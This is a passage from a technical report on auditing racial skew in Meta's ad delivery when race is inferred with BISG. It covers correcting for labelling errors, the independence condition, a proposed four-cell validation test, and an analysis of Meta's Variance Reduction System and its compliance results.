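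If we carry the chance variation through each step of the ad correction, the 5.5-point estimate has a standard error of 4.0 points, instead of the 1.5 that the published test uses. The estimate's $z$ returns to 1.4, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 13 points. The best estimate is a substantial skew against Black users, but the data are also compatible with no skew.

### Choosing the cut-off

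A stricter BISG cut-off raises $k$ but leaves fewer people to put on the list. For a valid test, the expected $z$ is roughly proportional to $k\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recipients per ad. In the North Carolina sample, moving from a 50% to a 70% cut-off would raise $k$ from 0.35 to about 0.45 if only the share of white people among those labelled Black changed. The expected $z$ would then rise even if the auditor lost a third of the recipients.

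The stricter list is also less typical of Black users. People whom BISG confidently labels Black tend to have distinctive surnames or live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, and an ad may reach them differently from other Black users. The choice of cut-off can therefore change the result in ways other than through $k$. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites earlier work showing that estimates of disparity are highly sensitive to the cut-off. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* reports earlier research showing that even the direction of the bias can depend on it. This would contradict the theorem about understated skew only if outcomes in lending followed true race alone, and they may not. An auditor should therefore fix the cut-off before running any ads and also report the results at one or two others.

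### Measuring the error rates locally

Auditors can't estimate $p$ from BISG's own probabilities. If those probabilities were accurate for North Carolina's voters, fewer than half of the people above a 50% cut-off would be wrongly labelled Black, and fewer than 30% of those above a 70% cut-off. The actual figures were 50% and at least 38%. BISG's probabilities were too high for the people it labelled Black in this sample, and auditors could discover this only by comparing its labels with recorded race.

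The rates also depend on the racial mix of the population the auditor draws the list from. Suppose BISG correctly labels 60% of Black people and 90% of white people, and mislabels the rest of each group as the other race.

| Population | Labelled Black but white ($p$) | Labelled white but Black ($q$) | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% Black, 80% white | 40% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 50% Black, 50% white | 14% | 31% | 0.55 |

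BISG performs equally well on each group in both places, but $p$ and $q$ differ greatly between the two places. An auditor who used the first row's rates for the second place would get the size of the skew roughly right, because $k$ is similar, but would badly misjudge how many Black people were on the list.

Error rates within each group also vary from place to place. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) compares BISG with self-reported race among North Carolina voters, grouped by the median income of their ZIP code area. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. The rate rose by 3.7 percentage points with each additional $10,000 of local income. An error rate measured across the whole state could therefore be badly wrong for a list drawn from rich suburbs.

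Better use of names may reduce the problem. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) tested four alternatives to standard BISG on voters whose surnames did not match BISG's surname list, for whom BISG falls back on a generic starting estimate. All four predicted race better than BISG, and the best one, which used the full name, did so at every level of neighbourhood income. For an ad auditor, better labelling raises $k$, which makes it more useful than any correction applied afterwards.

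Where no local file records race, the auditor has to borrow rates from elsewhere and show how much the estimate depends on them. In the North Carolina example, an error of 5 percentage points in $p$ would make the estimated skew about 12% too small or 17% too large. Sampling error matters less if the check is reasonably large. With 500 people of known race under each label, the standard error of $k$ is about 0.03, or 8% of its value. If the auditor corrects two ads in the same way, errors in $p$ and $q$ alone will not create a skew between them where none exists.

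### Buying a large enough sample

The correction doesn't give a valid test more power, so an auditor who wants to detect smaller skews needs better labels or more recipients. To detect the same skew, an audit that infers race needs roughly $1/k^2$ times as many recipients as one that uses true race, or about eight times as many with North Carolina's labels.

Clinical trials use the same reasoning. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considers a trial in which software reads patients' notes to find out whether a doctor has discussed the goals of their care. If the software finds a share $se$ of the real discussions and correctly rules out a share $sp$ of the other cases, then a true proportion $P$ appears as

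$$\hat{P} = se\,P + (1-sp)(1-P)$$

The difference between the two arms of the trial shrinks to $se+sp-1$ times its true size, and this factor corresponds to $k$. The researchers used the shrunken proportions in a standard power calculation before deciding what difference the trial could detect, and checked the power by simulation.

For the ad audit, the same calculation gives the following figures for an 80% chance of detecting an $S$ of 0.87 with a one-sided 5% test:

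| | Recipients per ad | Audience at $R = 0.065$ |
|---|---|---|
| True race | about 730 | about 11,000 |
| BISG labels, 50% cut-off | about 6,300 | about 97,000 |

This is affordable. In the college audit, $50 bought about 2,000 recipients, so 6,300 would cost roughly $160 per ad at the same price. An auditor without 97,000 suitable names could show the ads to a larger share of a smaller list. Both ads would then need the same larger budget, because Ali and colleagues found that budget alone can change who sees an ad. More people would also see both ads, which the $z$-test does not account for.

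### Reporting both results

The auditor should use the uncorrected test to decide whether to claim skew. The corrected estimate, with its full confidence interval, can then show how large the skew might be. The simplest way to get the interval is by simulation. The auditor draws random counts for each ad and random error rates consistent with the validation sample, applies the correction each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Repeating this with $S$ set to 1 for both ads shows how often the whole procedure raises a false alarm.

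Auditors who find no significant skew should report the smallest skew they could reliably have detected. With 30,000 people and the North Carolina labels, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting an $S$ of 0.76. With true race, the auditor would have the same chance of detecting a smaller skew, an $S$ of 0.92. An $S$ of 0.76 means that the ad reaches Black users at 61% of the rate for white users, so a null result from an audit using the North Carolina labels would not rule out serious discrimination.

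An audit should report the corrected figure alongside the uncorrected one, because a correction can overshoot. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared estimates of racial gaps in several outcomes with the gaps measured from true race. BISG without correction underestimated the gaps, while BIRDiE, the correction proposed by McCartan and colleagues, overestimated them. The ad correction can also overestimate the gap if delivery does not follow true race.

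## Testing whether delivery follows true race or inferred race

The correction for labelling errors works only if, among people of the same true race, the BISG label makes no difference to who sees the ad. The totals from an ordinary audit can't show whether this holds. With the North Carolina labels, a measured skew of 6.5 percentage points would mean a true skew of about 21 points if delivery follows true race, but under 3 points if delivery follows the labels.

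### Three cases with the same labels

The same list has 15,000 people labelled Black and 15,000 labelled white. About half of those labelled Black are not Black, and 14.4% of those labelled white are Black. The second ad is neutral and reaches 6.5% of everyone. The first ad is skewed, and its delivery rate ranges from 0.87 to 1.13 times that rate.

The cases in the table differ only in what determines the rate at which a person sees the ad. In the first case it is true race, and in the second it is the BISG label. In the third, true race and the label count equally, so people whose true race and label disagree see the ad at the neutral rate.

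| | Follows true race | Follows the BISG label | Follows both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, labelled Black | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Black, labelled white | 5.7% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Not Black, labelled Black | 7.3% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Not Black, labelled white | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| **Skew by true race** | 6.5 points | 2.7 points | 4.6 points |
| **Skew the audit measures** | 2.2 points | 6.5 points | 4.3 points |
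| **Skew after correction** | 6.5 points | 21 points | 13 points |

The true and corrected skews assume an audience that is half Black by true race, so that the rows are comparable. In the second case, 78% of the Black people on the list are labelled Black and see the ad at the low rate, while the other 22% see it at the high rate. The average rate for Black people is therefore 6.0%, compared with 6.7% for everyone else. In an evenly split audience, 47.3% of the ad's recipients would be Black, which is a skew of 2.7 points.

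The audit measures 6.5 points in that case because it sorts people by the same label that the platform follows. Here the labelling errors make the skew by true race look larger than it is. The correction assumes that they make it look smaller, so it enlarges a figure that was already too big. It estimates that the ad reached 3.2% of Black users and 8.0% of everyone else, a skew about eight times the true one.

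Nothing suggests that Meta's ordinary delivery uses BISG labels. But delivery that follows where people live would come close to following inferred race, because BISG relies heavily on location to distinguish Black users from white users.

The third case roughly models delivery based on behaviour that partly reflects neighbourhood. Black users whom BISG labels white, many of whom probably live in mostly white areas, see the ad at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 5.7% for other Black users. The uncorrected audit gets the skew nearly right, but only because two errors cancel. Mislabelling lowers the measured skew, and delivery that partly follows the labels raises it. The correction fixes only the first error, so it almost triples the estimate. This case is probably the closest to Meta's system, whose models use both behaviour and location, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

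### The independence condition

One formula covers all three cases. Let $Y$ be 1 if a person sees the first ad and 0 if not. Let $R$ be 1 if the person is Black, and $B$ be 1 if BISG labels the person Black. Then

$$\text{gap by label} = k \times \text{gap by race} + \frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, B \mid R)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

Each gap is a difference in the share of people who see the ad, and $k$ is the attenuation factor, 0.353 on this list. The covariance measures whether the label is correlated with seeing the ad among people of the same true race. This term must be zero for the audit to work, which in practice means that errors in inferred race must be unrelated to delivery within each true race. The term would also be zero if opposite patterns among Black and white users cancelled out, but an auditor has no reason to expect that.

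The correction divides both terms by $k$. This recovers the gap between the races, but it also multiplies any violation of the condition by 2.8. Suppose that, within each race, people labelled white see the ad 1 percentage point more often than people labelled Black. On the North Carolina list, this would add about 2.4 points to the corrected gap.

Imana and colleagues leave this kind of dependence to future work. An audit's totals alone cannot show which case applies. For example, a measured skew of 2.2 points could come from a true skew of 6.5 points in the first case or 0.9 points in the second. The problem is general. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for ranking systems, inferred labels cannot support an assessment of fairness without assumptions about their errors.

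### What other methods assume

*Fairness Under Unawareness* took up the question because of a dispute over car loans. US regulators had used BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine against a lender, and critics had evidence that the method exaggerated disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* derives the error that arises when analysts sort people by label. For the people labelled Black in an ad audit, the result simplifies to

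$$\text{rate among people labelled Black} - \text{rate among Black people} = p\,\Delta_1 - m\,\Delta_2$$

Here $p$ is the share of people labelled Black who are not Black, and $m$ is the share of Black people on the list whom BISG labels white. The other two terms compare delivery rates:

- $\Delta_1$ is how much more often people who are not Black see the ad than Black people do, when all of them are labelled Black.
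- $\Delta_2$ is how much more often Black people labelled white see the ad than Black people labelled Black.

If delivery follows true race, $\Delta_2$ is zero, and the error makes delivery to Black users look better than it is. If delivery follows inferred race, $\Delta_1$ is zero, and the error makes it look worse than it is. If delivery follows both, the two errors bias the result in opposite directions.

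One of the paper's examples shows how large the second error can be. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves disadvantaged applicants at a higher rate than advantaged ones in both places, 80% against 70% in the rich neighbourhood and 30% against 20% in the poor one. Overall, it approves 55% of the advantaged group and 45% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 10 points. An analyst who labels everyone by the majority group in their neighbourhood finds a gap of 46 points.

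Real mortgage data showed the same kind of error. The researchers used about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012, inferred each applicant's race from the racial make-up of their census tract, and compared the results with recorded race. Classifying applicants by inferred race overstated the disparities in approval, mainly because Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated were approved less often than those living elsewhere. Raising the probability required to assign a race made the overstatement worse. It also left more applicants unclassified, 63% at a 90% cut-off compared with 6.5% at 50%. An ad auditor who raises the cut-off to reduce classification errors could therefore increase the error caused by differences between neighbourhoods.

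The paper's alternative to assigning race labels is to weight each outcome by the person's race probabilities. The resulting estimate is correct if outcomes do not differ by race among people with the same surname and address. That condition is close to the second of the three cases above. In the mortgage data, the estimate understated the disparities.

**Using surnames within one place.** McCartan and colleagues assume instead that surname makes no difference among people of the same race who live in the same place. Suppose that 80% of the people with one surname in a ZIP code are Black, and 20% of those with another. If an ad reaches 6% of the first group and 9% of the second, then

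$$0.8\,b + 0.2\,w = 6\%, \qquad 0.2\,b + 0.8\,w = 9\%$$

where $b$ and $w$ are the delivery rates for Black and white residents. The solution is 5% and 10%. Both surnames come from one ZIP code, so a difference between neighbourhoods cannot distort the answer. The full method, BIRDiE, combines many surnames and places.

BIRDiE estimated the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters in North Carolina at 48.5 points, much closer to the actual 54.6 than the standard BISG-based estimate. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* also found BIRDiE the most accurate of the methods it compared for party registration, the kind of outcome BIRDiE was designed for.

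**Uncertainty about the race model.** In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) accept the weighted estimate and its assumption, and study how wide the estimate's confidence interval should be. Their method repeatedly resamples both the data used to build the race model and the data under study. In one simulation, with 100 people in the race-model data and 5,000 in the study data, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 54% of the time, compared with 94% for theirs. For BISG the extra uncertainty was usually negligible, because BISG draws on census-scale data. They conclude that bias is probably BISG's main source of error, so a more careful confidence interval would not protect an audit whose assumption is wrong.

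**Bounds instead of a single answer.** Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, combine two estimates. One is the weighted estimate. The other is the slope from a regression of the outcome on each person's race probability, and it plays the same role as the ad correction. It is off by

$$\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, b \mid R)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

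where $b$ is now the BISG probability of being Black. This is almost the same term that distorts the ad audit. The weighted estimate errs in the other direction if race still matters among people with the same probability, and if the two covariances have the same sign, the true disparity lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues check the signs on a small sample with recorded race. On voting data, their bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those from earlier methods.

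| Method | What it assumes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ad correction (Imana and colleagues) | Among people of the same race, the label makes no difference | Totals for each label and the error rates |
| Weighted estimate (*Fairness Under Unawareness*) | Among people with the same surname and address, race makes no difference | Each person's outcome and race probabilities |
| BIRDiE (McCartan and colleagues) | Among people of the same race and place, surname makes no difference | Each person's outcome, surname and place |
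| Resampling both datasets (Lu and colleagues) | The same as the weighted estimate | Each person's outcome, and data on the accuracy of the race model |
| Bounds (Elzayn and colleagues) | Two covariances have the same sign | Each person's outcome, and recorded race for some people |

All of these except the ad correction need individual outcomes, which Meta withholds from advertisers.

An ad auditor can still compute rough bounds from totals, although Elzayn and colleagues do not propose this. The ad correction supplies one end of the range. For the other, the auditor assumes that everyone with a given label sees the ad at that label's overall rate, whatever their race. If $x$ and $y$ are the measured rates for the Black and white labels, the estimated rates are

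$$\text{Black rate} = \frac{(1-p)\,x + q\,y}{1-p+q}, \qquad \text{other rate} = \frac{p\,x + (1-q)\,y}{1+p-q}$$

where $q$ is the share of people labelled white who are Black. In the three cases, the resulting ranges are 0.9 to 6.5 points, 2.7 to 21 points and 1.8 to 13 points. Each contains the true skew, but the upper end is seven or eight times the lower, and these figures don't yet include sampling error.

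The bounds can also fail. Suppose an ad for an expensive gospel festival reaches Black users more than white users, and people in rich areas more than people elsewhere. Black users whom BISG labels white would then see it most often. The two covariances would have opposite signs, and both ends of the range would understate the skew towards Black users.

### Whom BISG mislabels

Several recent studies, building on work by Argyle and Barber published in 2024, show that BISG's errors are not random, which makes the independence condition harder to accept. *STRATA* (2025) puts BISG's error rate for Florida voters at 15.1%, but overall rates don't show large differences by neighbourhood, such as the higher error rate for Black voters in North Carolina's richer areas. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* attributes that difference to BISG's use of each area's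 racial make-up, because BISG treats living in a mostly white place as evidence of being white.

*Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* found that, among voters whose surnames are missing from BISG's list, BISG did worst on white voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and on Black and Hispanic voters in the richest. Starting from a prediction based on the person's name greatly reduced this pattern.

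The problem especially affects audits that compare Black and white users. Black voters' surnames overlap more with white voters' than other minorities' surnames do, so BISG relies most on place to classify them. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* tested language models as a replacement for BISG. The link between neighbourhood wealth and being mislabelled as white fell by nearly half for Black voters in North Carolina, South Carolina and Alabama. It did not fall for Hispanic voters, because those with white-sounding names do tend to live in wealthier places.

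These patterns can violate the condition even if delivery has nothing to do with race. Suppose Black users are split evenly between the poorest and richest areas, and BISG labels 40% of them white in the poor areas and 65% in the rich ones. An ad reaches 5% of people in the poor areas and 10% in the rich ones. It then reaches 8.1% of Black users labelled white and 6.8% of those labelled Black. The BISG label therefore predicts which Black users see the ad, even though the platform has responded only to something like local income.

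Better calibration would not remove this dependence, because the people whose race a calibrated BISG gets wrong may still differ from the rest in income and behaviour. McCartan and colleagues likewise argue that accurate probabilities are not enough to estimate disparities in general unless they are perfect. *ℓBISG*, which estimates race from lists of names typical of each group, adds that accurate probabilities are necessary under either of the usual assumptions.

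*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used demographic information that Uber users had reported about themselves. According to Imana and colleagues, it found that inferring race could substantially understate or overstate disparities among Uber users, though it could still help to detect their direction. The overstatements are hard to reconcile with the independence condition, under which mislabelling people as Black or white can only shrink a disparity. Uber's outcomes differ from ad delivery, but an ad auditor should not assume that errors in inferred race always understate a disparity.

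### A four-cell test

Where voter files record race, an auditor could test the condition directly. The design proposed here, which nobody appears to have run, divides voters into four groups by true race and BISG label. These groups match those in the first table but exclude people who are neither Black nor white.

Each comparison needs one audience containing two cells, so that the platform can choose between them when delivering the same ad. Separate campaigns would not work because the platform would spend each cell's fixed budget on that cell, even if it would otherwise have shown the ad to users in another.

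1. Run BISG on the voter file with the same cut-off as the audit in question, and drop anyone who gets neither label.
2. Choose two ads already known to produce a clear racial skew. The for-profit and public college ads are good candidates, because with the colleges' own images they differed by 9 to 13 points.
3. Take Black voters labelled Black from one set of market areas, such as those around Raleigh, and an equal number of Black voters labelled white from another set, such as those around Charlotte. Upload them as one list.
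4. Run both ads to that list at the same time with equal budgets. Compute $D$ as in an ordinary paired-ads audit, but with the label in place of race.
5. Swap the areas, repeat the run, and average the two results to remove the effect of region.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for white voters with different labels, then for Black and white voters who are both labelled Black, and then for those who are both labelled white.

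The last two comparisons measure how much true race matters when the label is the same. Without them, a result of zero among Black voters could simply mean that the two ads were not skewed. For an ad as skewed as the one in the first table, the three cases predict these results:

| Comparison | Follows true race | Follows the BISG label | Follows both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters, by label | 0 points | 6.5 points | 3.5 points |
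| White voters, by label | 0 points | 6.5 points | 3.1 points |
| Labelled Black, by race | 6.5 points | 0 points | 3.5 points |
| Labelled white, by race | 6.5 points | 0 points | 3.1 points |

The full design needs 16 ads because each of the four comparisons uses two ads, and each ad runs in two regional versions. The first two rows of the table below give the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided 5% test. The last row gives the sample size needed for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1 percentage point. The costs are based on $50 for 2,000 recipients, as in the college audit, and the list sizes are based on each ad reaching 6.5% of the list.

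| Aim for each comparison | Recipients per ad, both versions combined | People on each list | Cost of all 16 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a 6.5-point difference | about 930 | about 7,200 | about $190 |
| Detect a 3-point difference | about 4,400 | about 34,000 | about $880 |
| Measure to within 1 point | about 19,200 | about 148,000 | about $3,800 |

Prices may have risen since 2023, and some cells may cost more to reach than others, so an auditor should begin with a small pilot. The main difficulty with the largest version is finding enough people. It needs about 74,000 from each cell in one set of market areas, which may be more than the voter file can supply. Using two ads with a larger skew would probably make the differences between the cells larger, so the test would need fewer people.

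A non-significant label effect in a small test is not enough to justify the correction. If the test could miss a 3-point effect, the corrected skew could be several points too high. The auditor should report the confidence interval for the label effect and recalculate the corrected skew at both ends.

The test could mislead if Meta matches voters in one cell to accounts more often than voters in another, though comparing two ads removes most of that problem. Higher rival bids in wealthy areas can also create a label effect if one college ad is more competitive than the other. The auditor should therefore check that both ads reached similar numbers of people.

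Errors in the voter file can make delivery seem to follow the BISG label even if it follows true race exactly. If a clerk records a white voter as Black, BISG will probably label that voter white, which puts the voter among the "Black voters labelled white". Such errors can therefore make up a larger share of this cell, even if they are rare in the file as a whole. Auditors could check a sample of the cell against another record of self-reported race.

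Black voters labelled white may be richer than those labelled Black, which could explain why they see an ad more often. The main test should still not adjust for differences in age, income or neighbourhood, because any link between label and delivery is a problem for the audit, whatever its cause. A second test could look for the cause by comparing Black voters from the same ZIP codes whose labels differ only because of their surnames. If the label effect disappeared, place would be the likely cause, and the assumption behind BIRDiE would look reasonable for ad delivery.

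The auditor should begin with ads outside housing, employment and credit, and test a housing ad in a separate experiment. Meta's Variance Reduction System relies on BISG to measure race, as Imana and colleagues note in their evaluation of it, so it could tie the delivery of ads in those three categories to the BISG label even if the underlying predictions do not.

The test is possible only in states whose voter files record race, where auditors don't need to infer it. Its results can help auditors decide whether to trust the correction in other states, where the link between race, income and neighbourhood may be different. Running the test in several states and on several pairs of ads would show how much the label effect varies. Auditors could use the correction with more confidence if the effect were small everywhere, but they should report the uncorrected skew with the wide bounds if it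 were large or unstable.

Meta could test more precisely, and without buying any ads, whether delivery follows true race or inferred race. Elzayn and colleagues note that the company has begun asking users to volunteer their demographics. For those who do, Meta could infer race with BISG and check whether inferred race predicts who sees an ad among people who report the same race. Volunteers may differ from other users, but Meta would have individual delivery records, and the check would not depend on market areas or voter files.

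## Reducing skew with inferred race: Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) combines inferred race labels with behavioural data. Outside auditors have only the labels, and Meta's ordinary delivery models, as far as anyone outside the company knows, have only the behavioural data. When a housing ad is reaching too few members of a group, VRS raises the ad's bids for users whose embeddings suggest that they belong to that group. VRS was trained to make this link using race inferred by BISG. Mistakes in inferred race can therefore change who sees an ad, as well as what an audit measures.

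VRS came out of a housing discrimination case. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook in 2019 over both the targeting and the delivery of ads, and the Justice Department filed a lawsuit and a settlement together in June 2022. In the *Settlement Agreement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and reduce differences, by sex and estimated race, between the people an advertiser targets and the people who see the ad. Meta switched VRS on for US housing ads in January 2023. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the company extended it to US employment and credit ads that October.

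### The gap that VRS measures

VRS compares two shares for each group. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the ad's impressions, where an impression is one showing of the ad to one person. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the targeted users received on Meta's platforms, from any advertiser, in the previous 30 days. Someone who saw 600 ads that month therefore counts ten times as much as someone who saw 60. If $d_g$ and $e_g$ are the two ratios for group $g$, Timmaraju and colleagues define an ad's variance as

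$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |d_g - e_g|$$

In Meta's Variance Reduction System, "variance" means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. It is unrelated to statistical variance.

Suppose the eligible ratios are 56% white, 19% Hispanic, 13% Black and 12% other, and an ad's impressions are 64% white, 17% Hispanic, 7% Black and 12% other. The differences are 8, 2, 6 and 0 points, so the variance is 8%, which is within the settlement's looser threshold of 10%. Yet relative to their eligible ratios, Black users saw the ad less than half as often as white users did. A fixed threshold in percentage points allows large relative differences for small groups.

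### From an impression to a bid

VRS runs in a loop while the ad is live:

1. When a user sees the ad, Meta adds the user's surname and ZIP code to a batch for that ad.
2. Once the batch reaches a set size, a separate tool runs BISG on it, totals the impressions for Black, Hispanic, white and other users, and adds random noise to the totals.
3. Meta adds the noisy totals to the ad's running count, empties the batch and recalculates the delivery ratios.
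4. The next time the ad enters an auction, a controller receives the user's embedding (the output of the user tower trained on clicks) and the sign of each group's gap. The sign tells it only whether the group has had too many impressions so far or too few.
5. The controller votes on whether to raise the ad's bid for this user. A second controller votes on the basis of gender, and the bid goes up only if both vote to raise it.
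6. Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed factor and runs the auction as usual.

Timmaraju and colleagues used past auctions to choose a factor for raising bids that would have moved a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. They also tried a version that lowers the bid unless the controllers agree to raise it, using a factor that would have moved the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time. Taken literally, that rule lowers the bid when the controller for either race or gender would raise it and the other would lower it.

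Because the controller receives only the sign of the gap, it reacts the same way to a shortfall of 1 point as to a shortfall of 20. It therefore keeps correcting until the measured gap is close to zero, when noise may start to flip the sign. Meta adds fresh noise to every batch, so the total noise grows with the number of batches, but more slowly than the number of impressions. Meta has not published the batch size or the amount of noise, but as a hypothetical example, if it added noise with a standard deviation of 5 impressions to each group's total in every batch of 100, a group's share would be uncertain by about 2.9 points after 300 impressions and 0.5 points after 10,000.

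### What the controller learns

Meta trains the controller on simulated auctions, built from its logs, in which the system raises bids at random. The engineers keep the raised bids that led to an impression and group them into batches. Each batch earns a single reward:

$$\text{reward} = -\sum_g \mathrm{sign}(v_g)\,\Delta_g$$

Here $v_g$ is the group's gap ($d_g - e_g$) before the batch, and $\Delta_g$ is BISG's estimate, with noise added, of how many impressions in the batch went to group $g$. If Black users are under-served and everyone else is over-served, the formula gives 30 − 70 = −40 for a batch with 30 impressions for people labelled Black and 70 for others.

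A neural network gives each impression a score based on the user's embedding and the signs, and training adjusts the network until the scores in each batch add up to roughly the reward. One batch can't reveal which 30 of the 100 people had the Black label. Over thousands of batches, however, certain embeddings turn up more often when the reward is high, and their scores rise. The noise averages zero, so it slows this learning without pushing it in any direction. When only Black users are under-served, the score for embedding $e$ should end up close to

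$$f(e) = 2\,P(B=1 \mid e) - 1$$

where $B=1$ means that BISG labels the person Black. The controller votes to raise the bid when $f(e)$ is positive, which happens when the Black label is more likely than not. In other words, Meta has trained a probe for race, with BISG labels in place of true race.

The consequences for true race that follow are deductions from the published reward. Nobody appears to have measured them.

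Suppose first that BISG's errors are unrelated to behaviour among people of the same true race, which is close to the independence condition that audits need. Let $\alpha$ be the share of Black users whom BISG labels Black, $\beta$ the share of other users whom it labels Black, and $\pi(e)$ the probability that a user with embedding $e$ really is Black. Then

$$P(B=1 \mid e) = \beta + (\alpha-\beta)\,\pi(e)$$

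As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the probability of a Black label rises with $\pi(e)$, so the controller ranks users by their probability of being Black even though many of its training labels were wrong. But the errors move the cut-off. With $\alpha$ at 60% and $\beta$ at 10%, a Black label is more likely than not only when $\pi(e)$ exceeds 80%, so Black users with less distinctive behaviour would get no help.

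Suppose that embeddings also carry information about neighbourhood. The study that compared BISG with North Carolina's voter file found that BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest. If the controller could identify a Black user in one of the poorest areas, it would estimate the probability of a Black label at about 60% and raise the bid. For a Black user in one of the richest areas, it would estimate that probability at less than 35%, so it would leave the bid alone or lower it. This would happen even if the embedding identified the second user's race perfectly, because the controller would also have learned where BISG makes mistakes.

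### Meta's results and the compliance targets

Timmaraju and colleagues ran VRS in the simulator and then for two weeks on live traffic. They report how much it reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10%, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
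| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These are relative reductions, and the paper doesn't give the starting level. If 40% of ads had exceeded the threshold for race, a 54% cut would leave about 18% above it. Lowering bids produces a large improvement. Lowering a bid for an over-served group reduces variance whether or not anyone in the under-served group sees the ad as a result.

Results for race were worse than for gender in every version. This may be because Meta takes gender from users' profiles and sorts it into two groups, but estimates race using BISG, with four groups. Embeddings may also contain less information about race, but the tests can't separate these explanations.

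The compliance targets had the same pattern. A U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court (2023) set out the share of housing ads that had to fall within each threshold. For race, the target for larger ads at the 10% threshold rose from 72.2% in April 2023 to 81.0% by that December. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta paid and the Justice Department approved, reviewed the figures every four months. The table gives the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

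| Attribute | Variance at most | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though about one larger ad in seven still had a racial variance above 10%.

Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It also simulated a population of users and ads, ran its own version of BISG on them without noise, and compared the output with Meta's. The number of people in each group differed by at most about 0.02%. This is good evidence that Meta applied BISG correctly, but because both used BISG, the comparison doesn't test whether the labels match people's true race.

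When Meta processed the same invented data 30 times, noise made the measured variance of one ad range from 3.1% to 14.1%. Across all the ads, noise changed average coverage by less than a percentage point. Raising the BISG cut-off from 50% to 60% lowered the average variance, so the measured result depends partly on how the labels are assigned.

### Why success by BISG can miss true race

If labelling errors are unrelated to delivery within each race, and there are only two groups, the relationship is simple:

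$$\text{variance by BISG} = (\alpha - \beta) \times \text{variance by true race}$$

With $\alpha$ at 60% and $\beta$ at 10%, an ad that just meets the 10% threshold has a variance of 20% by true race. If VRS brings the measured variance to zero, the true variance is also zero, but this may not hold when the controller has learned BISG's mistakes.

The table uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 Black and 1,000 white users who are equally active. Without VRS, an ad reaches 6% of the Black users and 14% of the white users. The fourth column assumes a controller that evens out delivery by true race, and the last column assumes one that evens it out by BISG label. To do this, the second controller multiplies the chance of seeing the ad by 1.4 for everyone labelled Black and by about 0.87 for everyone labelled white.

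| | Users | Viewers without VRS | Controller tracks true race | Controller tracks the BISG label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, labelled Black | 600 | 36 | 60 | 50 |
| Black, labelled white | 400 | 24 | 40 | 21 |
| White, labelled Black | 100 | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| White, labelled white | 900 | 126 | 90 | 109 |
| **Variance by BISG** | | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Variance by true race** | | 20% | 0% | 14% |

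Both controllers succeed completely by Meta's measure. But the controller that tracks the BISG label removes less than a third of the real skew, and Black users whom BISG labels white see the ad even less often than before.

An auditor who infers race with BISG would also miss the problem. In the last column, the ad reaches 10% of the people with each label, so the measured skew is zero. Correcting for labelling errors means dividing this skew by $k$, which still gives zero. Auditors of housing ads therefore need data on true race, or at least a method of inferring it whose errors differ from BISG's.

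### The external evaluation

The best evidence on true race comes from Imana and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of VRS, which used the race that North Carolina voters had reported. They turned VRS on by declaring an ad to be a housing ad, and left it off by running the same ad without the declaration. Meta requires real housing ads to carry the declaration, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours to a list of 30,000 people. Testing the six ads on three separate audiences for both race and gender gave 36 pairs of declared and undeclared copies, 18 for each attribute.

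VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 ads, so there was less to correct.

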